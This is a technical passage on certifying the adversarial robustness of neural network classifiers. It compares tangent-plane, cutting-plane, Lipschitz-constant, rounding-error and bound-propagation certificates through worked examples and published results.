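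The running example has one hidden value h, with h ≥ 2y₁ − 4, h ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ − 1 + h ≤ 0. Eliminating h leaves the region y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and 3y₁ + y₂ ≤ 5. The distance from (3, 1) to the nearest point of this region is the true distance given in the table.

The norm must also be written with linear inequalities. For l_∞, one extra variable t bounds every |y_i − x_i|, and the program minimises t. For l_1, each coordinate gets its own bound, and the program minimises their sum. The l_2 norm instead gives a convex quadratic program. To classify digits, Pfrommer and colleagues used a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200 and 50 units, and no feature map. Its l_∞ program has 784 + 250 + 1 = 1,035 variables. Limiting each pixel to between 0 and 1 adds only simple bounds and gives the exact distance for an attacker who must submit a valid image.

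Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, whereas finding the true distance for a general ReLU network is NP-hard. The sign constraint accounts for this difference, but it also limits what small networks can compute. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (2024) uses the fact that every input-convex network translates into a linear program of similar size, so a function with no small linear program has no small input-convex network either. One example is the weight of the heaviest matching in a graph, where a matching pairs up vertices that are joined by edges. Fast algorithms compute this weight, but an input-convex network needs exponentially many units to do so.

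A polynomial-time algorithm can still be much slower than two passes through the network. Amos and colleagues judged the linear program impractical for their optimisation tasks, partly because solvers don't benefit from the work done to speed up neural networks on graphics processors.

The min-max method of Anderson and colleagues also gives exact distances here, because a convex piecewise-linear score is its special case with a single inner maximum. A binary search finds the largest safe radius by solving a convex optimization problem at each step.

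### Exact distances from more gradients

The layers are not necessary for an exact answer. The certificate uses the tangent plane at the input x, but a convex function lies above its tangent plane at every other point too. Take any point y and let v be the gradient there. Every point z in C satisfies

g(y) + v·(z − y) ≤ 0

so C lies inside the half-space that this inequality describes. The distance from x to the half-space is a sound certified radius:

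r_y(x) = [g(y) + v·(x − y)] / ‖v‖_q

A negative result carries no information and counts as zero. Setting y = x gives back the tangent-plane radius.

In the running example, the score at (1, 1) is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the tangent plane there is y₁ + y₂ − 1, which equals 3 at the input (3, 1). Dividing 3 by the gradient's dual norms, 1, √2 and 2, gives radii of 3, 2.12 and 1.5, which are the true distances. This plane is lower at the input than the original one, 3 instead of 5, but it is so much less steep that it reaches zero farther from the input.

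If g is negative somewhere, some tangent plane gives the exact distance. For the l_2 norm, this follows from a lemma in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025). If z is the point of C nearest to x, then x − z is a multiple of some subgradient v of g at z. The score at z is zero, so the plane there gives the radius v·(x − z)/‖v‖₂. This equals ‖x − z‖₂ because v and x − z point the same way. For other norms, *Geometric problems* derives the dual of the distance problem, which is to find the hyperplane that best separates x from C. The two problems have the same optimal value under the same condition, so the best plane again gives the true distance.

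A program doesn't know the nearest boundary point in advance, but it can approach it with a cutting-plane method. As explained by Boyd, in *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, each subgradient of a violated constraint cuts away a half-space that cannot contain a solution. Applied to the distance to C, the method goes as follows:

1. Compute the tangent plane at x, which gives a half-space that contains C.
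2. Find the point nearest to x that lies in all the half-spaces so far. Its distance from x is a certified radius.
3. Evaluate the score at that point. If it is zero or less, the point belongs to C and the radius is exact.
4. Otherwise, add the tangent plane at that point and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a linear program under l_1 and l_∞, with constraints from observed gradients rather than weights. Each round only adds constraints, so the radius never shrinks. A user can stop after any round and keep a sound certificate.

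In the l_1 version of the running example, the half-space from the input is 3y₁ + y₂ ≤ 5. Its nearest point to the input is (1.33, 1), where the score is still 1.33. The gradient there is (1, 1), which adds the half-space y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. The intersection of the two half-spaces is exactly C, so the next radius is 3 and the method stops. One extra gradient is enough for all three norms.

Using several planes together can give a larger radius than using the best of them alone. At the input (4, 0), the l_2 distance to C is √5, or 2.24, and the nearest point is the corner (2, −1). The planes with gradients (3, 1) and (1, 1) give radii of 2.21 and 2.12 separately, but the intersection of their half-spaces gives 2.24. A single plane could give this distance only with the gradient (2, 1), one of many subgradients at the corner. With the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at zero, automatic differentiation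 would return only (1, 1) there, not (2, 1).

For a ReLU network, the method ends after finitely many rounds because each new gradient must come from a linear piece that the program has not yet used. But there can be very many pieces, and the list of half-spaces grows with every round. For the l_2 norm, *Classification and regression using an outer approximation projection-gradient method* (2015) describes a variant that needs only two half-spaces at a time, the latest tangent half-space and one that replaces all the earlier ones.

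Other cutting-plane methods have a limit on the number of steps. Boyd gives one for a method that always queries the centre of gravity of the remaining region. This method needs at most about 1.51 d log₂(R/r) steps in d dimensions to find a point in a convex set that contains a ball of radius r and lies within a ball of radius R. For 784 pixels and R/r = 1,000, this is about 11,800 gradients. The bound is a worst case, and computing the centre of gravity is very hard, so the result mainly shows that the number of queries grows roughly linearly with the dimension, rather than exponentially as it does when a Lipschitz constant is the only assumption.

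Another option that takes less computation is to compute one extra gradient at the point where the first plane reaches zero and keep the larger of the two radii. This takes roughly twice the computation of using the first plane alone. One could also store the tangent planes from a few thousand points and reuse them, since each plane is valid for every input. Certifying a new input would then take one dot product per stored plane.

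For a convex g without a feature map, the certificate is loose because it uses a single gradient, not because it ignores the architecture. A solver can use the weights to find the best plane in one program, but the weights can't give a larger radius than that plane does.

### Why absolute values block the exact distance

Neither method works in general for classifiers with the feature map (x, |x|). Both can find the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, but for the score |x| − 1 at x = 3, that distance was already exact, at 2, and the l_1 radius was still only 1. More gradients cannot help in that case because g is linear, so every tangent plane is the same.

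Finding the exact distance requires a search over the inputs, which means a search over features (u, v) with v = |u|. These features don't form a convex set. For a single input number they form a V, which contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1). Relaxing the equation to v ≥ |u| makes the set convex and still gives a sound lower bound on the distance. But for the diamond-shaped score 1 − v₁ − v₂, the program could then make v arbitrarily large and would return a distance of 0, as it would for a network with negative weights.

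The relaxation is exact if g never decreases as an absolute-value feature grows. The score is then a convex function of the input, and both methods work directly on the inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues don't impose this condition, which would defeat the purpose of the feature map.

Without the condition, the problem is hard even with access to every weight. *Absolute value linear programming* (2023) shows that linear programs with absolute values can express 0–1 integer programs, since x is 0 or 1 exactly when |2x − 1| = 1. *An Overview of Absolute Value Equations* (Hladík, Moosaei and colleagues, 2024) surveys the simpler problem of solving Ax − |x| = b for a square matrix A, which is also NP-hard.

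That problem reduces to computing a distance. The function g(u, v) = ‖Au − v − b‖₁ is convex, and an input-convex network with one hidden layer can compute it, because each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units. With the feature map (x, |x|), the score is zero at the solutions of the equation and positive everywhere else. The true distance from any other input is therefore finite if the equation has a solution and infinite otherwise. A polynomial-time method for computing exact distances for all such classifiers would solve an NP-hard problem.

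Fixing the sign of every x_i − μ_i makes the feature map linear and the distance problem convex again, so one could solve the problem exhaustively, once for each combination of signs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and thus 2^3072 combinations, but many are irrelevant at small radii because a coordinate that differs from its mean by more than the radius cannot change sign.

If no coordinate can change sign within distance R of the input, the score is convex throughout the ball of that radius, and the input gradient gives a sound radius when capped at R. For 1 − u − v at x = −1, the input gradient is zero and R is 1, so the certified radius is 1, twice what the theorem gives. Among thousands of pixels, though, a few will usually lie very close to their channel's mean, which makes R tiny.

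## Lipschitz constants computed from the layers or built into them

Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a certificate for every class, whether or not the score is convex, but it requires a known valid constant. Finding a network's smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so researchers either compute an upper bound from a trained network's weights or design the layers so that they know a constant in advance.

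### Multiplying the layers' constants

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Under l_2, a layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, since ReLU and most other activations have a constant of 1.

Because power iteration can underestimate the largest singular value, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration starts with the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never below the largest singular value. The singular values of MᵀM are the squares of those of M, so the same calculation on MᵀM, followed by one more square root, gives another upper bound that is at least as tight. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 0), one step lowers the bound from 2.45 to 2.30, and the true value is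 2.29. If the iteration stops early, the bound is looser but still valid.

The product is loose because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million. Activations widen the gap, because a ReLU unit that is off passes on no change, while the product is computed as if every unit were on.

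The running example, g(x) = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − 4), adds a linear branch with l_2 Lipschitz constant √2 to a ReLU branch with constant 2. Their sum, 3.41, is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of g. At the point (3, 1), where the score is 5, this bound gives a certified radius of 5/3.41 = 1.46. The exact constant is √10, or 3.16, the length of g's largest gradient, (3, 1).

The bound also depends on how one writes the network. Combining the two branches into one layer with rows (1, 1) and (2, 0), followed by output weights (1, 1), gives a bound of 2.29 × √2 = 3.24. Replacing ReLU(2x₁ − 4) with 2ReLU(x₁ − 2) does not change the function, but it raises the bound to 3.62 and reduces the radius at (3, 1) from 1.55 to 1.38. The tangent-plane radius is 1.58 for both versions because its formula does not use the layers.

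### Bounding all the layers together

A semidefinite program can take into account how the layers fit together. The best-known one is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It compares the network's behaviour at two inputs. Let Δv be the difference between the two values entering a ReLU unit, and Δz the difference between the two values leaving it. ReLU never has a slope below 0 or above 1, so Δz lies between 0 and Δv, which one can write as a single inequality:

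Δz (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0

LipSDP gives each unit i a non-negative weight λ_i and looks for the smallest L such that

L²‖Δx‖₂² − ‖Δy‖₂² ≥ Σ_i λ_i Δz_i (Δv_i − Δz_i)

for all possible differences, where Δx is the difference between the inputs and Δy the difference between the outputs. In the actual network the right-hand side is never negative. The left-hand side is therefore never negative either, which makes L a valid Lipschitz constant. In the running example there is one ReLU unit, and setting λ = 10/3 proves the exact constant, L = √10.

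The program's main matrix has a row for every unit in the network, so solving it becomes very slow for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the problem into one small problem per layer and pass a matrix from each layer to the next, so that the work grows only linearly with depth. They compared upper bounds for random networks with five inputs and 100 units per layer:

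| Layers | Product of layer constants | LipSDP, in blocks of ten layers | ECLipsE-Gen-Local, within distance 1 of one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28,052 | 0.78 | 0.0000017 |
| 50 | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1,086 | 1,902 |
| 70 | 9.5 × 10¹⁴ | 37,483 | 11,026 |

The product is therefore at least 36,000 times too large for the 30-layer network and at least 25 billion times too large for the 70-layer one. Each bound in the last two columns took five to seventeen minutes to compute.

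### Constants for a small region

The last column contains local constants, which apply only inside a ball around one input. Xu and Sivaranjani compute them layer by layer, starting from the first. At each unit, they use the constant of the layers so far to bound how much the unit's input can vary within the ball. The ReLU's slope is exactly 1 if that input stays positive and exactly 0 if it stays negative. These narrower slope ranges give tighter constants for the next layer. Hein and Andriushchenko used the same idea for a single hidden layer.

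The local bound tightens greatly as the ball shrinks. For a random 30-layer network whose layer product was 3.1 × 10¹⁰, the bound was about 940,000 in a ball of radius 1 and 0.009 in a ball of radius 1/25. In the smallest ball, of radius 1/3,125, it was 0.0015, which equals the length of the gradient at the centre. No valid bound can be smaller than that length.

But the certified radius cannot exceed the radius of the ball. Xu and Sivaranjani examined this on an MNIST network with three hidden layers, which they had trained with a penalty on its gradients. For each of 20 test images, they tried eight balls with radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The results for the first image show the compromise:

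| Radius of the ball | Local constant | Margin / (√2 × constant) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 60.0 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 1/64 | 34.9 | 0.0197 | 0.0156 |
| 1/256 | 6.1 | 0.1135 | 0.0039 |

The layer product for this network was 236, which gave the same image a radius of 0.0029. Averaged over the 20 images, the best local radius was 0.0122 and the radius from the product was 0.0020, a ratio of 6.1. In the largest ball, the constant was 60 for all 20 images, already about four times smaller than the product, so most of this gain did not come from local information.

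These radii are probably still far below the true distances. When Xu and Sivaranjani attacked the network with perturbations of size up to 0.5, about forty times the mean certified radius, it still classified more than 95% of the test images correctly.

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, derive a local certificate for a linear predictor A applied to a representation map Φ, which is a feature map that the network learns. They select some of the ReLU units that are off at x and calculate a distance ρ within which all of them stay off. For a first-layer unit with input weights w and constant b, that distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, the linear classifier's distance formula. Units that stay off contribute nothing, so one can delete their rows from the weight matrices and multiply the norms of the smaller matrices to get a local constant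 l for Φ. The certified radius is

min{ ρ, margin / (2‖A‖₂ l) }

Deleting more units reduces l but also reduces ρ, so Muthukumar and Sulam use a binary search to find a good compromise. They report that the resulting constants are typically two to three times smaller than the global one.

### The slope at the input and the worst slope

At the input (1.5, 2), the running example's ReLU unit is off and the score is 2.5. Deleting the unit leaves a slope of √2, but this constant is valid only up to a distance of 0.5, because the unit switches on at x₁ = 2. The certified radius is therefore 0.5, rather than the 2.5/√2 = 1.77 that the formula would give without this limit. Any larger ball includes points where the slope is √10, for which the formula gives 2.5/√10 = 0.79. Dividing the margin by the steepest slope in a ball therefore never certifies more than 0.79 at this input, even with exact local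 constants.

| l_2 radius at | (3, 1) | (1.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the branch constants, 3.41 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| Exact global constant, √10 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Tangent plane | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| True distance | 2.12 | 1.77 |

The tangent-plane radius at (1.5, 2) is 1.77, which is the true distance. Because g is convex, the formula can use the slope at the input, √2, without a cap. At (3, 1), the slope at the input is the steepest slope of g, so the exact global constant gives the same radius.

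When φ is the identity, the tangent-plane radius is never smaller than the Lipschitz radius in the same norm, because no gradient can be longer than the Lipschitz constant. With other feature maps, the tangent-plane radius can be smaller. For example, the diamond-shaped score 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| has an l_1 Lipschitz constant of 1, so at (0.2, 0.1) the Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 0.7, which equals the true distance and is twice the tangent-plane radius.

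### Layers that preserve length

After ordinary training, the true distances to the decision boundary may themselves be small. Brau and colleagues therefore argue that training should both control the constant and push the boundary away from the data. Such training can help considerably. One of the networks that Murray tested was trained to have large certified radii, and in exact arithmetic a global constant from its layer norms certifies 95.7% of MNIST test images at an l_2 radius of 0.3. That radius is about 25 times the mean radius that Xu and Sivaranjani obtained for their MNIST network with a much more elaborate estimate.

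The most direct approach builds every layer with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. For l_2, designers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound does not loosen with depth. The activation should also preserve slopes. ReLU loses part of the signal, which lowers the margins, while the absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. With an overall constant of 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, and computing it takes only one forward pass.

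Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes extra computation. Many earlier methods computed each orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one, for example with matrix inversions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every training step. It approximates the rotation with a few matrix products and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

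LipNeXt also replaces convolutions. A single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image edges preserves length only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts to move information between pixels and orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

LipNeXt had the best results of any Lipschitz-based method in most comparisons when it appeared in January 2026:

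| Data set | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | l_2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

The best earlier ImageNet figures in the comparison were 40.7% at radius 36/255, from a network with 86 million parameters that was also trained on generated images, and 14.2% at radius 1. The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained models because training for the larger radius greatly reduces accuracy.

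LipNeXt certificates cover every class, unlike feature-convex ones. But an existing network needs new layers and retraining to get a LipNeXt certificate, and the proof that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is 1 depends entirely on its layers.

### Boolean functions and the l_∞ norm

Orthogonal layers don't have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under l_∞. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, √2), which raises its l_∞ norm from 1 to 1.41. In d dimensions, an orthogonal matrix can increase the l_∞ norm by a factor of up to √d. The usual alternative is to limit the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit to at most 1, and to apply an activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to each unit separately.

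Zhang and colleagues proved that such networks cannot certify some very simple classifications well. They considered inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, labelled by a rule that depends only on the number of ones, such as "at least one coordinate is 1" (logical OR). Any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart under l_∞, so a nearest-neighbour classifier achieves a certified radius of 1/2 on all of them. But for every such rule that doesn't give all inputs the same label, there is a data set on which no network of the usual kind can certify a radius above 1/(2d) at every point, where d is the number of coordinates. For d = 784, this limit is about 0.0006.

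The difficulty comes from weighted sums whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. If a unit has to detect whether any of d inputs is 1, at least one input has an absolute weight of at most 1/d, so switching on that input alone changes the sum by at most 1/d. Earlier units can each give their full weight to one input, but a later unit then has to combine their outputs and has the same limit. The maximum of the inputs would detect any of them at full strength, and its l_∞ constant is only 1. Yet no network of the usual kind with this weight limit, however large, can approximate the maximum on inputs between 0 and 1 with a worst-case error below 1/2 − 1/(2d), which for large d is only slightly better than the error of 1/2 from always outputting 1/2.

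An l_∞-distance neuron avoids this limit. It computes

y = ‖x − w‖_∞ + b

and its constant is 1 by the triangle inequality. If every entry of w is −1 and b = −1, then for inputs between 0 and 1 the output is the largest input. Zhang and colleagues show that two layers of these neurons can represent every Boolean function. Networks that sort their values in pairs, an earlier design called MaxMin, need a depth that grows in proportion to d to do the same, and at least eleven layers just to compute the maximum of 784 inputs. Earlier researchers had used at most four, because deeper ones were hard to train.

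Zhang and colleagues then designed SortNet, whose units sort all their inputs and take a weighted sum of the sorted list. They make the weights decrease geometrically, so that the sum equals the average maximum of a random subset of the inputs and training can estimate it without sorting. On CIFAR-10, SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 56.9% at an l_∞ radius of 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255. Its certified radius is half the margin, again computed in one forward pass.

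The Boolean results also show why Lipschitz certificates depend so much on the architecture. A good function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 exists for these data sets, but the standard layers cannot represent it.

### Converting a radius to another norm

Cullen and colleagues convert an l_2 radius r to an l_∞ radius of r/√d, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an l_2 radius r guarantees safety under l_∞ only up to r/55.4.

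The l_2 radius of 36/255 that researchers often use therefore becomes an l_∞ radius of 0.65/255. Pixel brightness usually comes in steps of 1/255, so this radius does not cover an attacker who changes every value by one step. Covering an l_∞ radius of 8/255 would require an l_2 radius of 443/255, about four times the largest radius that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

LipNeXt reached 55.8% certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 108/255, which guarantees an l_∞ radius of 1.95/255. This result used 512 million parameters and generated training images. Without generated images, its certified accuracy was at most 45.9%. SortNet, which certifies l_∞ robustness directly, had already reached 56.9% in 2022 at the slightly larger l_∞ radius of 2/255. But that guarantees an l_2 radius of only 2/255, so each network gives weak guarantees in the other's norm.

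For a feature-convex network with the identity as φ and gradient v, the direct l_∞ radius is the score divided by ‖v‖₁, while converting the l_2 radius gives the score divided by √d ‖v‖₂. The direct radius is never smaller, and the two are equal only if all entries of v have the same absolute value. If 300 of the 3,072 entries have the same nonzero absolute value and the rest are zero, the direct radius is 3.2 times as large. The l_2 radius is also a valid l_1 radius, but the direct l_1 radius can be up to √d times as large. In the running example at (3, 1), conversion gives 1.12 under l_∞ and 1.58 under l_1, while the direct radii are 1.25 and 1.67.

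### Rounding errors in the deployed network

The certifier that Tobler and colleagues verified computes its constants in exact arithmetic, but the network it certifies runs in floating point. Murray found that the looseness of Lipschitz certificates is not enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. In three ordinarily deployed image classifiers, the decision for some certified inputs changed within the certified distance, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the usual radii found no such failure for any certified test image.

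An attacker who controls the weights can produce much more serious failures. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and subtracted its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and such constants do not affect the Lipschitz bound. But near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the information in the scores. The altered network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another valid image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates.

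A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding makes the output jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the constant L of the exact network and limits how far the executed scores can differ from the exact ones. To certify a radius ε at x, the following must hold for every rival class:

computed margin − Lε − E_x − E_ball > 0

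Here E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every point within ε of x. The proof compares the computed margin at x with the exact one, then with the exact margin at the perturbed input, and then with the computed margin there. To find the error terms, the program multiplies the error from each layer by roughly the norm of the next weight matrix and adds the new rounding error. It also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format. Murray verified the theory in Rocq, a proof checker, but not the Python program that implements it.

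The correction rejected all the false certificates. For five of six models, it lowered the share of certified test inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points, but for CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are very large compared with the radius of 0.141. A network with the same architecture lost only 1.2 points on handwritten characters. Measuring the actual rounding errors before deployment, by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic, raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%.

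The method cannot certify a network if the width of any layer multiplied by the number format's relative rounding error is 1 or more. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in a 16-bit format with a relative rounding error of 1/256, and its layers are up to 5,792 units wide, so the method could not certify LipNeXt if the network also ran in that format.

Tangent-plane certificates have the same weakness, since a convex network is not exactly convex once a computer rounds its values. Murray's error bounds could in principle correct them too, but these bounds use the norms of all the weight matrices, so the corrected certificate would then depend on the architecture.

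## Bounds propagated through the layers

A Lipschitz certificate reduces each layer to one number, the most that the layer can stretch any change. Bound propagation uses much more of the architecture. It starts from a ball of allowed inputs and computes a guaranteed range for every unit in the first layer, then in each later layer up to the score. If the lower bound on the score is positive, no perturbation in the ball changes the decision. Each run tests a single radius, so programs usually find the largest certified radius by binary search.

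### Interval bounds

The simplest version stores a lower and an upper limit for each unit. To get the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. To get the highest, it uses the opposite limits. ReLU never decreases, so the method can apply it to the two limits directly. This takes roughly twice the arithmetic of running the network once, so the amount of arithmetic grows as mn² for m layers of n units.

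In the running example, g(x) = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − 4), the score at (3, 1) is 5. If each coordinate can change by up to r, the linear part is at least 3 − 2r and the input to the ReLU is at least 2 − 2r. For r above 1, the lower bound on the ReLU's output is zero, so the score is at least 3 − 2r. This bound stays positive until r = 1.5, which is the true l_∞ distance to the decision boundary.

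Interval bounds are exact here because both terms are smallest at the same corner of the square, (3 − r, 1 − r). In general they take the worst case of each term separately, even when no single input produces both. Consider a variant with a different linear part:

h(x) = (x₂ − x₁ + 4) + ReLU(2x₁ − 4)

This equals x₂ + 2 + |x₁ − 2|. At (3, 1) the score is 4, and the true l_∞ distance to the decision boundary is 3. But the interval calculation uses x₁ = 3 + r in the linear part and x₁ = 3 − r in the ReLU, which gives a lower bound of 4 − 4r for small r. It therefore certifies a radius of only 1.

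These conflicts build up with depth. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* measured how loose the interval bound was on 90 test problems for fully connected MNIST networks. In 16 of them, the bound was below the smallest margin found by sampling, and the gap was at least 200,000 times that margin.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Tighter methods track how each unit depends on the inputs, so that conflicting terms can cancel. Two of the best known are Fast-Lin (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*) and CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*).

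Suppose that the input z to a ReLU unit lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the unit simply outputs z, and if u is at most zero, it outputs 0. Only an unstable unit, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation:

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any a between 0 and 1

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range, and the lower line passes through its kink. Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope, u/(u − l). CROWN usually sets the lower line's slope a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the ReLU and the lower line, (a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2.

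To bound the score from below, the program works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The last substitution leaves a linear function of the inputs, v·y + c, which never exceeds the score inside the ball of radius r around x. Its minimum over that ball is v·x + c − r‖v‖_q, by the same dual-norm argument as for a linear classifier, so the method works for every l_p norm.

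But the program needs the limits l and u for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines, and each limit requires its own backward pass. Zhang and colleagues give the total running time as O(m²n³) for m layers of n units, so doubling the depth makes the calculation four times as long and doubling the width makes it eight times as long. Interval bounds are faster by a factor of order mn, or about 7,000 for seven layers of 1,024 units.

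On two large networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, CROWN's average radii were 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. Both methods did much better than Fast-Lip, a companion to Fast-Lin that bounds the local Lipschitz constant instead of the output. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's average l_∞ radius was about 20 times as large as Fast-Lip's.

### Choosing the slope

Because every slope a between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower bound, a later method, α-CROWN, can adjust the slopes of all unstable units by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound on the score. The bound is still valid if the search stops early.

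For the running example and its variant, the methods give these l_∞ radii at (3, 1):

| Method | Running example g | Variant h |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fast-Lin | 1.26 | 2.41 |
| CROWN, usual slope | 1.25 | 2 |
| Optimised slope | 1.5 | 3 |
| Tangent plane | 1.25 | 2 |
| True distance | 1.5 | 3 |

CROWN's slope rule does worse than Fast-Lin's on both functions, although it did better on average in the experiments.

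To see where the figures for g come from, replace ReLU(2x₁ − 4) with a(2x₁ − 4). The score is then at least

(1 + 2a)x₁ + x₂ − 1 − 4a

At (3, 1) this plane has the value 3 + 2a, and the dual norm of its gradient is 2 + 2a, so the certified radius is (3 + 2a)/(2 + 2a). The ReLU's input is 2 at (3, 1) and can vary by 2r either way, so u is always larger than |l| and CROWN sets a = 1, which gives a radius of 1.25. The best slope, a = 0, gives 1.5. For h, the best slope is 1/2.

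With a = 1, the plane is 3x₁ + x₂ − 5, the tangent plane at (3, 1), so CROWN and the tangent-plane certificate give the same radius. The other slopes also give supporting planes of g, which touch its graph but never rise above it. These planes touch it along the kink at x₁ = 2, where both the plane and the score equal x₂ + 1. Optimising the slope therefore finds the same plane that the cutting-plane method found with one extra gradient.

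Much of this holds for every input-convex ReLU network whose feature map is the identity. The weights on hidden values are non-negative, so a lower bound on the score uses only the lower lines, which are valid for all z, not just between l and u. Every choice of slopes therefore gives a plane that lies below the score everywhere, and a program can skip the slow calculation of the hidden units' ranges. Setting the slope to 1 for units that are on at x and to 0 for units that are off gives the tangent plane at x.

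With a single hidden layer, CROWN always makes this choice because the range of each unit's input is centred on its value at x, so u ≥ |l| exactly when that value is zero or more. CROWN's radius then equals the tangent-plane radius in every norm, although it takes more computation to find. In deeper networks the ranges are generally not centred, and the two radii can differ. The best slopes give the true distance at any depth, because the problem of finding them is the dual of the exact linear program for convex networks.

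Unlike the tangent plane, propagated bounds also certify the other class. The running example assigns (1.9, −2) to that class with a score of −1.1. Within l_∞ distance r, the linear part is at most 2r − 1.1, and the ReLU is at most 2r − 0.2 once r exceeds 0.1. The sum of these bounds stays negative until r reaches 0.325, the true distance to the decision boundary.

### The loss from treating units separately

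In a non-convex network, some hidden values have negative weights, so the lower bound on the score also uses upper lines. Even the best slopes may then not be enough. Consider this function of a single input s between −2 and 2:

f(s) = 0.25 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s)

The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the score never falls below 0.25. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −1.75, CROWN's usual slope gives −0.75, Fast-Lin gives −0.5 and the best slope gives −0.25. All four are negative, so none certifies the decision. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* builds large convolutional networks from pairs of units like these because they are hard for such methods to verify.

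The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, form a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation of a single unit can be tighter. The remaining error comes from relaxing the two units separately, although they depend on the same s. At s = −1, for example, the second ReLU outputs zero, but its triangle allows any value up to 0.5.

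In *CNN-Cert*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2019) compared certified radii with true distances on an MNIST network small enough for an exact solver, with two layers of 20 units each. The true l_∞ distance averaged 0.083. A linear program that used the whole triangle for every unit certified 0.0372 on average, and a much faster method with one lower line per unit certified 0.0371. The two radii are almost equal, so optimising the lines further would hardly have helped, and both are only about 45% of the true distance. The averages cover only ten images, but Weng and colleagues also found exact distances two to three times as large as their certified radii on small networks.

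### Branch and bound

A program can remove this error by splitting the problem into cases. In the last example, if s is at least zero, both units are on and the score is exactly 1.25. If s is negative, the second unit is off and the score is 0.25 + ReLU(s + 1), which is at least 0.25. The score is positive in both cases, so one split certifies the whole range.

Branch and bound repeats this step. It picks an unstable unit and creates two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off. It bounds the score in each, discards every subproblem whose lower bound is positive, and splits the others again. With k unstable units, there can be as many as 2^k subproblems. Once every unit has a fixed state, the network is linear within each remaining subproblem, and a linear program can solve it. The method therefore gives an exact answer for a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors, if it runs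 to completion.

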